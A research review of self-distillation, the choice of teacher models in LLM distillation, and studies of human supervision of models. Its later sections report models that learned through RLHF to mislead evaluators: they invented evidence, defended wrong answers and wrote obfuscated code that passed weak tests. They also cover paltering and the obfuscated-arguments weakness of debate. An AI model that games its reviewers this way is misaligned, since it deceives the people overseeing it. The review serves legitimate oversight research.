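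In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) measured where the solution gives the copy an advantage. They cut the student's attempts short at various points and let the model continue with or without extra text. The table shows how often the continuation reached the correct answer.

| Extra text | Failed attempts, Qwen3-1.7B | Failed attempts, Qwen3-4B | Successful attempts, Qwen3-1.7B |
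|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 77% | 67% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 37% | 91% |
| None (the student) | 37% | 50% | 95% |

The smaller model rescued 77% of failed attempts with the solution and 37% without it. The solution made little difference on attempts that had originally succeeded. The copy can therefore help most on failed attempts, which made up 72% of the answers that the smaller student wrote during training. Most of these failed attempts had reached the length limit before giving an answer.

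But the copy rescues failed attempts with information that the student won't have on a new problem. The final answer alone raised the rescue rate from 37% to 61%, so much of the copy's advantage came from knowing the answer.

### Why the student learns an average

Hossain and colleagues proved that a student can't fully match a teacher whose advice depends on text hidden from the student. Let $z$ be everything the student can read (the problem and the answer so far) and $r$ the hidden text. The teacher's probability for the next token $a$, $q(a \mid z, r)$, changes with $r$, but the student's probability, $p(a \mid z)$, can't because the student doesn't see $r$.

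The usual measure of the distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{p(a)},$$

which is zero only if $q$ and $p$ are identical. Training lowers its average over all the hidden texts that could accompany $z$. If $\bar q$ is the average of the teacher's probabilities over those texts, and $q_r$ is the teacher's distribution for one of them, this loss splits into two parts:

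$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_r \,\|\, p)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_r \,\|\, \bar q)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p).$$

The first part of the loss doesn't contain $p$, so training can't reduce it. The second part is zero when $p = \bar q$, so the best possible student learns the teacher's average advice.

#### An example with two hints

Suppose a student often reaches a point where the answer is either 3 or 7, and the two are equally likely given what it has written so far. A short check would always show which is right. Before training, the student checks 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it is right 90% of the time. The teacher gets one of two hints, "the answer is 3" or "the answer is 7".

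| Next step | Student before training | Teacher with hint "3" | Teacher with hint "7" | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write 3 | 10% | 90% | 5% | 47.5% |
| Write 7 | 10% | 5% | 90% | 47.5% |
| Check | 80% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The teacher is right 95% of the time with either hint. The student learns the average of the last two sets of advice and guesses 95% of the time, so its accuracy falls to 52.5%. The loss at this token can't fall below about 0.46. The teacher seldom needs to check because it has the hint, so it trains the student not to check, even though checking would have found the answer.

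In the linear theory of weak supervision, a student drops the parts of its teacher's answers that it can't represent, which helps the student if those parts are errors. In this example, the student can't represent the teacher's correct knowledge, so it drops that knowledge.

The result depends on what the student can work out for itself. If it could tell from the problem that the answer was 3, only one hint would be possible, and the average would be the same as the teacher's advice. This fits Hossain and colleagues' measurements, in which the full solution raised the success rate on failed attempts by 40 percentage points for the smaller model but only 17 for the larger one, which could work out more by itself. Their proof leaves out Zhao and colleagues' limit on how much any one token can add to the loss, so real students may not end up exactly at the average.

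Researchers in robotics had already studied this problem, which they call the imitation gap. Robert and Qader describe a self-driving system in which one model learned to drive with access to the exact layout of the scene, and a second learned to imitate it from camera images. This worked because the images contained the information the first model had used. When a learner can't recover the teacher's information from its own observations, imitation can produce provably poor behaviour.

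### Fitting the advice to the student

Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, worked out what kind of teacher would improve the student's own success rate. Let $p(a)$ be the student's probability of taking step $a$. Let $A(a)$ be how much better the student does on average after that step than it usually does from the same point, when it continues by itself. A small update towards the teacher then points in the same direction as reinforcement learning on correct rewards if the teacher's probabilities are proportional to

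$$p(a)\, e^{A(a)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ makes the advice stronger. In the example with two hints, the student always succeeds after a check and succeeds half the time after a guess. Its usual success rate is 90%, so $A$ is $+0.1$ for checking and $-0.4$ for guessing. The ideal teacher would encourage the check, while the teacher with the hint discourages it.

In practice, nobody knows $A$ for every step. Ardywibowo and colleagues instead train the teacher alongside the student. They reward the teacher for correct answers and penalise it for straying from what the student would write. On MATH, their method matched GRPO's accuracy while generating about a thirteenth as many tokens. Their mathematical result covers only a single update with an ideal teacher, so it doesn't guarantee that joint training will work.

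Hossain and colleagues changed which answers the teacher scores. Their method, OASIS, samples eight answers per problem and trains only on the shortest correct one. The teacher gets, as extra text, another of the student's attempts at the same problem, usually one that failed. OASIS needs the final answers but no worked solutions. Averaged over three mathematics competitions, it raised the scores of models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters by 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2 points. Standard self-distillation raised them by 3.1, 2.0 and 0.1.

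Part of this difference came from the short training runs. When standard self-distillation was trained on more problems and for longer, it scored only 0.1 points below OASIS with the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.0 below with the 8-billion-parameter model. OASIS generated four times as many answers in that comparison, and most of the results come from single runs.

A third approach is to show the teacher only part of the solution. Du and colleagues broke each solution into steps and showed the teacher only the steps that the student's answer had already established and those that followed directly from them. They also gave less weight to advice that was either obvious or extremely surprising to the student. Students trained this way solved 72.5% of problems from four competitions at least once in eight attempts, compared with 65.9% for students trained with full solutions.

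### Which extra information helped

In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of extra text, keeping the rest of the training the same for each model size. A "strategy" names a method or theorem, a "framing" describes the problem without choosing a method, and a "category" gives only the problem's area of mathematics and the type of object involved. The table shows the average of each student's best scores on three competitions.

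| Extra text | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The full solution worked best for the smallest student, while shorter texts worked slightly better for the two larger ones. The full solution also changed the teacher's probabilities the most at every model size, so a larger disagreement between teacher and student didn't always mean that the student learned more.

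Most surprisingly, the category worked about as well as the solution, even though it averaged only 18 tokens, compared with 657 for the solution, and gave almost no help with solving the problem. This suggests that much of the gain came from something other than the extra text.

#### Gains without any extra text

The likely source is a second difference between teacher and student. Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason at length first, in a thinking mode. Zhao and colleagues had the student write its training answers directly while the teacher scored them in thinking mode, and Tian and colleagues did the same. The teacher would therefore disagree with the student even if both were given only the problem.

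Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* by removing the extra text and keeping the difference in mode. They evaluated the students in thinking mode on 384 problems. The table shows how much Qwen3-1.7B improved after 100 updates.

| Extra text | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.7 |
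| Correct final answer | 2.4 |
| Full reasoning, including false starts | 2.4 |
| Polished solution | 3.1 |

Training without any extra text produced more than half of the largest gain. The polished solution added 1.3 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for testing six kinds of text. After 50 updates, a different model, SmolLM3-3B, gained 2.0 points more with the full reasoning than with no text. By 100 updates, all the SmolLM3 students were worse than before training, with or without extra text.

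Hossain and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. For Qwen3-1.7B, the difference in mode accounted for 55% of the disagreement between teacher and student, and the content of the solution accounted for 30%. For Qwen3-4B, the solution's content accounted for only 17%. Du and colleagues' student had no thinking mode, which may be why full solutions didn't help it.

#### Harm to models that reason at length

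When Zhang and colleagues had the student write its training answers in thinking mode too, the same kinds of extra text made both models worse. Robert and Qader describe a study by Kaur and colleagues in which self-distillation cut the scores of thinking models by up to 17% but helped models trained only to follow instructions.

In Kaur and colleagues' explanation, which resembles the example with two hints, a teacher that has read the solution has little reason to write "wait" or "maybe", so the student learns to reconsider less often. Zhang and colleagues' results are evidence that this explanation is incomplete. Their teacher discouraged such words in both modes, yet students improved in one of them, and weakening the training signal on those words barely changed how often students used them.

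#### Critiques, answers and feedback from running code

Robert and Qader propose that extra text helps only if the student could reconstruct it when working alone, and they rank the final answer as the riskiest kind of extra text. This follows from the averaging argument, but the evidence is mixed. In one study they cite, where the teacher was a separate, stronger model, the final answer lowered the student's score from 63.0% to 59.5%, while hints about the steps raised it to 71.3%. In Tian and colleagues' self-distillation experiments, the final answer worked about as well as the full solution for the two larger students.

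The strongest result for critiques in the review comes from Kara and Ersoy, whose critic copied the correct steps of the student's answer and rewrote only the wrong ones. A teacher given this critique produced a student 5.3 points better than a teacher given the reference solution. The critique changed the teacher's probabilities mainly where the student had made a mistake, while the solution changed them throughout the answer, even where the student was right. But rewriting the wrong steps is much more than Jin and colleagues ask of a weak critic, so this result doesn't show that a weak model could write such critiques.

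For programming, the extra text can be error messages from running the student's code, and a successful attempt if there is one. Hübotter and colleagues introduced this method, called SDPO, and reported a score of 48.8% on a set of programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026) noticed that the students had trained on the same problems they were scored on, with some of the tests held back. They repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and scoring. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, after 200 updates.

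| Student | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The Qwen3-8B student improved by 18.4 points on unseen tests for the problems it had trained on. The same pattern appeared in science. Training on chemistry questions with SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% with GRPO. But its average score in the other four subjects tested fell by 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 1.6.

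The averaging argument may partly explain the failure on new programming problems. A student that recognises a training problem can match its teacher by recalling the solution, even without being shown the hidden text, but it has no solution to recall for a new problem. Adhinarta and colleagues also found that SDPO students wrote fewer distinct programs for each training problem than GRPO students did, which is consistent with memorising particular solutions.

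## Experiments: distillation from stronger and weaker teachers

When the teacher is a separate model, a developer can usually choose from more than one candidate. In several experiments, a less capable teacher produced a better student than a more capable one did.

### What a full set of probabilities adds

In ordinary pretraining, the target at each step is the one token that actually came next. In distillation, the target is the teacher's probability for every possible token. If the teacher gives token $a$ a probability of $q(a)$ and the student gives it $p(a)$, the distillation loss is

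$$-\sum_a q(a) \log p(a),$$

which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose that after "She poured a cup of", the next word is "tea" 50% of the time, "coffee" 40% and "milk" 10%. Each text shows the student only one of these words. If it is "milk", training makes "tea" and "coffee" less probable, although both are more common. A good teacher supplies all three percentages at once, whereas a student learning from text alone would need about 100 texts with this phrase to estimate the 40% for "coffee" with a standard error of five points.

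The teacher's probabilities therefore remove noise, but they also contain the teacher's mistakes. With enough text, a student could learn the percentages without a teacher, and a teacher that puts "coffee" at 20% would only mislead it.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how much worse a student does when it sees only some of the teacher's probabilities. Storing every probability for two trillion tokens would take about 260 petabytes, so developers have a reason to keep only the largest. Keeping the top 128 raised the student's loss by 0.11. Training partly on the actual next token as well brought the loss to within 0.01 of what students reached with all the probabilities. Students that learned only the teacher's top choice became overconfident, and more training made this worse.

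### How the student's loss depends on the teacher's

Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. They measured each model's loss on new text from the same source. A loss of 2.48 means that the model gives the actual next token a geometric mean probability of about 8%.

The teacher's size and training mattered only through the teacher's own loss, $L_T$. For a student with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, the fitted formula for the student's loss is

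$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

The second term is the extra loss from the student copying the teacher imperfectly, and it shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The factor $g$ depends on $L_T$ and on the loss the student would have reached by training on the text alone. For a given student, $g$ grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy.

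The table applies the published coefficients to a student with 198 million parameters that trains on 128 billion tokens. Each teacher has trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher (text only) | – | 2.48 |
| 0.5 billion | 2.52 | 2.54 |
| 1.8 billion | 2.25 | 2.45 |
| 7.8 billion | 2.00 | 2.47 |
| 12.6 billion | 1.93 | 2.48 |

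The smallest teacher is worse than no teacher. The second-smallest helps the most, and the largest gives the student almost no advantage over plain text. Past some point, a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. The predicted difference between the second-smallest and largest teachers is about 1%, no bigger than the formula's typical error. But in actual training runs, Busbridge and colleagues also saw students get worse as teachers improved.

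Distillation helps this student much more when text is scarce. With 4 billion tokens and no teacher, the formula predicts a loss of 2.79, and every teacher that Busbridge and colleagues tried at that budget gave the student a lower loss than text alone. Given enough text, ordinary pretraining always matches distillation. If a developer would have to train a teacher just for one student, Busbridge and colleagues recommend training the student directly.

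### Teachers weaker than the student

A student larger than its teacher could reach a lower loss than the teacher, but only with limited data. As the number of tokens grew towards 512 billion, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. Oliveira and Paquette's two-layer students likewise became copies of their teachers when they had unlimited labels.

This explains where the student ends up but not why it outperforms the teacher at first, as Busbridge and colleagues acknowledge. Their formula can't describe that early advantage either, because it always adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss, which makes the student's loss higher than the teacher's.

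The result suggests that adding more weak labels may not keep improving a student, but these students started from random weights, so they had no earlier knowledge to elicit.

#### Mixing a weak teacher with real text

A weak teacher can be more useful if the student also learns directly from the text. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens. Each taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. The student's loss was a weighted average of the distillation loss and the ordinary pretraining loss, and Lu and Liu tried six weights for each teacher.

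The table shows the student's improvement over ordinary pretraining, with the best weight for each measure. The two text columns give the reduction in perplexity (the exponential of the loss), first on text like the training data and second on 11 other collections, including code, law and mathematics. "Questions" is the relative gain in accuracy on 15 benchmarks. The last column gives the result on text like the training data when the student learned only from the teacher's probabilities.

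| Teacher | Familiar text | Other text | Questions | Familiar text, teacher only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 30B tokens | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% | −31.6% |
| 0.7B, 50B tokens | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% | −21.8% |
| 1.7B, 50B tokens | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% | −5.9% |
| 1.7B, 300B tokens | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% | +1.6% |
| 8B, 30B tokens | +3.2% | +5.4% | +4.3% | +1.4% |
| 8B, 100B tokens | +4.2% | +8.9% | +3.2% | +3.8% |
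| 8B, 300B tokens | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% | +3.9% |

Training only on a weak teacher's probabilities seriously harmed the student. When those probabilities made up only 20% of the loss, even a teacher less than half the student's size gave small gains on unfamiliar text. A teacher with the same size and training as the student also helped, although it had learned nothing that the student couldn't learn from the text. This fits the idea that a teacher's probabilities are useful partly because they are less noisy than single tokens, while the text keeps the student from copying the teacher's mistakes.

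The strongest teacher was not the best on any of the three measures. On the benchmark questions, the 8-billion-parameter teacher became less useful the longer it trained, even though its own accuracy rose from 42.7% to 46.6%.

The benchmark differences are small, however. The student scored 40.1% without a teacher, so a relative gain of 4.3% is less than two percentage points. Two models with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of data with different random seeds, scored 42.9% and 42.2%. This relative difference of 1.7% is as large as the weak teachers' gains and the drop from 4.3% to 2.8%. Picking the best of six weights also slightly inflates every teacher's gain. The results on other text are more dependable, because changing the seed changed perplexity on that text by less than 1%.

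On familiar text, the teacher's loss predicted the student's improvement regardless of the teacher's size, especially when distillation had most of the weight. This agrees with Busbridge and colleagues' formula. On unfamiliar text, the relationship did not hold, and smaller teachers often improved the student more than larger ones with the same or lower loss. A formula fitted to one kind of text may therefore predict poorly which teacher produces the most useful student.

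### Mistral's choice of teacher

Mistral ran into the same problem when it built a family of small models. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), it removed layers and dimensions from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 to make a student with 14 billion parameters. It trained that student on the larger model's probabilities, then repeated the process to make students with 8 and 3 billion parameters.

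Mistral compared Mistral Small 3.1 and the much stronger Mistral Medium 3 as teachers for pretraining the 14-billion-parameter student. The smaller teacher gave better results across the benchmarks, even though Mistral did not shorten the student's training to offset the extra compute the larger teacher used. In post-training, when the student learned to follow instructions, the Medium model was the better teacher.

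The pretraining comparison has an important confound. The student started as a pruned copy of Mistral Small 3.1, so it probably already resembled one teacher much more than the other. The result is good evidence about which teacher works better for a pruned student, but weaker evidence that a student trained from scratch would also do better with the smaller teacher.

A teacher's training mattered as well as its size. In pretraining, a 3-billion-parameter student became stronger at mathematics and code when it learned from the instruction-tuned version of Mistral Small 3.1 than when it learned from the base version, with little difference in general knowledge. In post-training, a model tuned on human preferences was always a substantially better teacher than one with only supervised fine-tuning, and the advantage remained after the student had its own preference training.

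The largest and smallest finished students both outscored their teacher, Mistral Small 3.1, in mathematics but not in factual knowledge. On MATH, the 14-billion-parameter student solved 67.6% of the problems and the 3-billion-parameter student solved 60.1%, compared with 55.8% for the teacher. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the teacher scored 79.3%, the largest student 74.9% and the smallest 59.2%. Mistral doesn't isolate the cause of the gain in mathematics, which could be due as much to the students' training text as to distillation.

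### When the data already contain what the teacher knows

In post-training, a teacher much stronger than its student can still fail to improve it. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Tulu 3, a public set of 939,000 instructions with responses. Students with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters learned either from the Tulu 3 responses alone or from the responses first and then also from the teacher's probabilities.

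With 10,000 examples, distillation raised the average score on five benchmarks by up to 5 points, but the advantage shrank as the data grew. On the full dataset, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 51.6% with fine-tuning alone and 51.5% with distillation, although its teacher scored 66.4%. Training on responses sampled from the teacher gave 50.5%.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the teacher could teach the student little because both had learned from the same examples. They replaced it with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has the same number of parameters but much broader post-training, and the student gained about 4 points on the full dataset. Because the two teachers are the same size, the gain probably came from the new one's extra training. Such training may also be why Mistral's students benefited from a more capable teacher in post-training.

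Distillation sometimes lowers a student's scores. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated earlier experiments in which students learned from teachers' worked solutions to mathematics problems. The earlier work had found that small students learned more from weaker teachers, but it had not compared the students with their own scores before distillation. In most cases those scores were higher, so the experiments had mostly measured which teacher lowered scores less.

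Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by at least 30 points. They let each teacher supply all of its correct solutions, whereas the earlier work had kept only problems that both teachers solved. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, and eight of those showed signs of a capacity gap. When they compared a teacher that wrote short solutions with one that wrote long ones, only two of ten tasks showed such signs. When one teacher was far better than the other at a task, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's students.

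Most of the stronger teachers' advantage came from solving more problems and so supplying more examples, rather than from better explanations. The results for individual tasks are rough, since most come from a single run on a small test set.

### Why a better teacher can be worse

The oldest explanation is that a small student can't represent what a large teacher knows. That alone would explain why the teacher's extra knowledge doesn't help the student, but not why it can make the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues show how this harm can arise in a simple linear model whose weights have a limited total size.

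Suppose the truth consists of four patterns, each with a weight of 1, and the squares of a model's weights can sum to at most 1. A teacher that has learned only two of the patterns gives each a weight of 0.71, for a squared error of 2.17. A teacher that has learned all four can give each a weight of only 0.5, but its error is 1. A student that can represent only the first two patterns copies the teacher's weights for those. Its error is 2.17 with the first teacher and 2.5 with the better one, because the better teacher uses half of its allowed squared weight on patterns the student can't represent. In the earlier theory of filtered error, this means the better teacher makes larger errors in the part that the student copies.

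Experiments with small networks support this account. On an artificial task that mixed easy and hard questions, widening the teacher helped the student at first but eventually hurt it. Training a teacher of fixed size on more data had the same effect, so the cause was how much the teacher had learned, not its size.

Slow learning may explain part of the gap. In *Implicit Neural Representation Facilitates Unified Universal Vision Encoding* (2026), an image model at first did worse with a larger teacher than with one close to its own size, but after enough training it did better with the larger teacher. For image classification, this took up to 40 passes through the data. If the gap had come from a fixed limit on what the student could represent, more training would not have closed it.

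#### Overconfidence

An overconfident teacher would give its mistakes too much weight in the student's training. Busbridge and colleagues checked for this and found that their teachers' confidence differed from their accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average, so overconfidence can't explain the capacity gap in those experiments.

Confidence may still matter, because students matched their teachers least well where the teachers were most confident. A large teacher might recognise a famous quotation and justifiably assign 99% probability to the next word. A small student can't distinguish the quotation from an ordinary sentence, so it can't identify when that confidence is warranted. This resembles self-distillation with a hidden solution, where the student can't reproduce the teacher's guidance and learns an average of it instead.

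#### Mismatch with what the student writes

In on-policy distillation, the teacher has to judge text that it would not have written itself, which helps explain why strong teachers sometimes fail after pretraining. This difficulty can't have caused the capacity gap in pretraining, because there the teacher and student read the same existing text.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares two teachers for the same student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The teacher trained with GRPO had lower benchmark scores but produced the better student. Its likely next tokens also overlapped more with the student's at the start of distillation. The other teacher's overlap later caught up, but its student still performed worse.

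Some disagreement between teacher and student is unrelated to reasoning. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes teachers that gave a token a low probability only because they would have split the same text into different tokens. Training then penalises the student for text that the teacher would have given a higher probability if it had been tokenised differently.

Too much agreement between teacher and student is also unhelpful. In *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), the best students had teachers whose likely tokens overlapped moderately with the student's at first and more as training went on. Measuring this overlap doesn't require correct answers, but the increase is visible only after training has begun.

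*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a more direct test: whether the teacher's average token score is higher for the student's right answers than for its wrong ones. Among the teachers compared, the result closely predicted how training would go, and more capable teachers did not always do better on the test. A developer can run it before training, but only on questions with known answers.

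## Studies with people as the supervisors

Most of the supervisors in these experiments were models or programs, partly because experimenters can easily measure a model's mistakes. Developers also train models on people's judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually with a reward model. If people approve some wrong answers because the answers sound right, the student can earn more reward by sounding right.

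### More approval without more right answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF improves a student's answers or only makes them more convincing. In the reading task, Llama-2-7B answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for each answer. In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test for the problem (34 tests on average).

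The reading student was trained twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments for the same task. The other was trained on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbots' replies.

For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded the student if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They based this rule on a pilot in which their evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

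People then judged the student models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training. For reading, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, which would take about fifteen minutes to read in full. For programming, ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes per answer and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

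| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The students' true accuracy hardly changed. People approved more answers, but mostly because they accepted more wrong ones.

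With the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed. Some of these errors were "not sure" answers, which Wen and colleagues counted as rejections. If half of a student's answers are right, $J$ equals one minus twice the share of wrong verdicts. On that assumption, the evaluators' $J$ fell from 0.37 to 0.09 in programming and from 0.14 to −0.17 in reading with the task-specific reward. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, a student trained further on verdicts with a negative $J$ would get worse.

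The trained reading student invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for its wrong answers, while the untrained student sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming student wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One of its programs passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained student's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

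Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible evaluators could not explain the result. The programmers also spent slightly longer on the trained student's work. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the students for being correct in a control experiment, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often than after the original training. The main cause was therefore the imperfect rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

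The experiment is good evidence that training can exploit the weaknesses of people in a hurry. It is less informative about experts with plenty of time, whom Wen and colleagues did not test. The rewards also came from reward models and a testing rule, so the students learned to satisfy a substitute for human judgement. The effect then carried over to people.

### Ratings given before and after the outcome

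Follow-up work has looked at what people know when they give a rating. A customer who rates a shopping assistant straight after a conversation can only judge how good the purchase sounds. *RLHS* (2025) instead collects ratings after simulating what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the product lacks a promised feature. In trials with people, assistants trained this way helped customers reach their goals more often and left them more satisfied than assistants trained on immediate ratings.

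This remedy works only if the consequences of a mistake become visible and the simulation includes them. A customer soon notices a missing feature, but a rare bug in a program may go unnoticed for years.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF, including paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). In a shopping test, the share of answers that received the top rating rose sharply after training, to more than 80%, and all four kinds of misleading language became more common. These results extend the concern to everyday advice, but the study counted misleading statements and didn't measure how often they would have fooled people.

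### Helping people find mistakes

If people miss a student's mistakes, another model can point them out. In an OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues asked people to look for flaws in summaries. With model-written critiques, people found about 50% more flaws, including some that human writers had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the measurements suggested that these models could also recognize flaws they did not mention.

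In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into programs and trained a critic model to describe them. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports.

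False reports can make a reviewer reject good work. Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of sound programs and 60% of faulty ones. With a critic's help, the reviewer accepts only 30% of the faulty programs, but false reports lower the figure for sound programs to 85%. $J$ still rises from 0.35 to 0.55, so the critic improves the training signal. If false reports had lowered the figure for sound programs to 60%, $J$ would have fallen to 0.30.

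The way a model presents its help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check factual claims with an AI assistant. People trusted the assistant appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence, but relied on it too much when they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence.

Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of assistance don't test it on subtle, misleading errors, though Saunders and colleagues did. A critic that finds ordinary bugs may help less with a student whose training has removed the mistakes reviewers usually notice.

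#### Trials with stronger models

Other researchers have tested whether people can get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues let non-experts question an unreliable assistant before answering difficult questions. The participants did better than either they or the assistant did alone. However, nobody had trained the assistant to hide its mistakes.

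In a debate, two models or people argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. Researchers have tried this on the dataset Wen and colleagues used for their reading questions, with mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two-turn debates did not help people. Michael and colleagues (2023) held longer debates between people and found that judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who was wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used models as debaters and reported that human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

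In the two successful trials, the debaters could read the passage and the judges could not. These trials show that a person can supervise someone who has more information than they do, which is easier than supervising someone whose reasoning they can't follow.

A known weakness of debate, called the obfuscated arguments problem, is that a debater can defend a false conclusion with an argument so long that neither the opponent nor the judge can find the mistake. If an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound, but no single step looks wrong enough to attack. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal for AI debate, thinks later experiments were too underpowered to detect this problem, and wants more trials with people and datasets built to provoke it.

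### When experts disagree about the right answer

All these trials used tasks with known answers. Much of a human supervisor's work involves tasks without them, where even the supervisor's accuracy is uncertain.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied judgements of AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements, then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only labels in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals, each with a preferred proposal.

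They estimate that human researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so that score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

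Researchers who agree on 77% of pairs may each be right more or less often than 77% of the time. If all researchers are equally accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, two who are each right 87% of the time would agree on about 77% of pairs, because they agree both when both are right and when both are wrong. If the labels are as reliable as one such researcher's judgement, a perfect judge would score only 87% against them. Researchers who share a bias could agree just as often and be right much less often.

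When selecting pairs, Baig and colleagues removed judgements that researchers were unsure about, so agreement on ordinary proposals is probably lower than 77%.

*TasteVal* (2026) avoids some of these problems by scoring predictions against experimental results, and the best model beat human experts on that measure. The two benchmarks cover different tasks, so these findings do not contradict each other, but they show that a model can agree with people less than experts do and still predict results better. Experimental results can't settle every question in safety research, because some proposals concern future systems. For these, a developer has to rely on human judgement or wait.

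### From small models to people

Burns and colleagues used weak models in place of people, and they acknowledge two important ways this may make the problem look too easy.

Human errors may be easier for a student to imitate than a small model's errors, because a language model trains on a huge amount of human writing and so gets much more practice at predicting people than at predicting a particular small model. Ease of imitation matters because Burns and colleagues' students stopped improving on their supervisors once imitation became trivial.

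Pretraining data also contains human answers to many of the test questions, which may make it easy for a student to do better than its weak supervisor. A future model would have no such answers for tasks that no person can do.

In the usual weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor labels the questions before the student learns from them, so the student can't cause new mistakes in the labels. Wen and colleagues' experiments show that a person who judges the student's own answers can be persuaded by them, so the person's error rate, like a model judge's, can rise during training.

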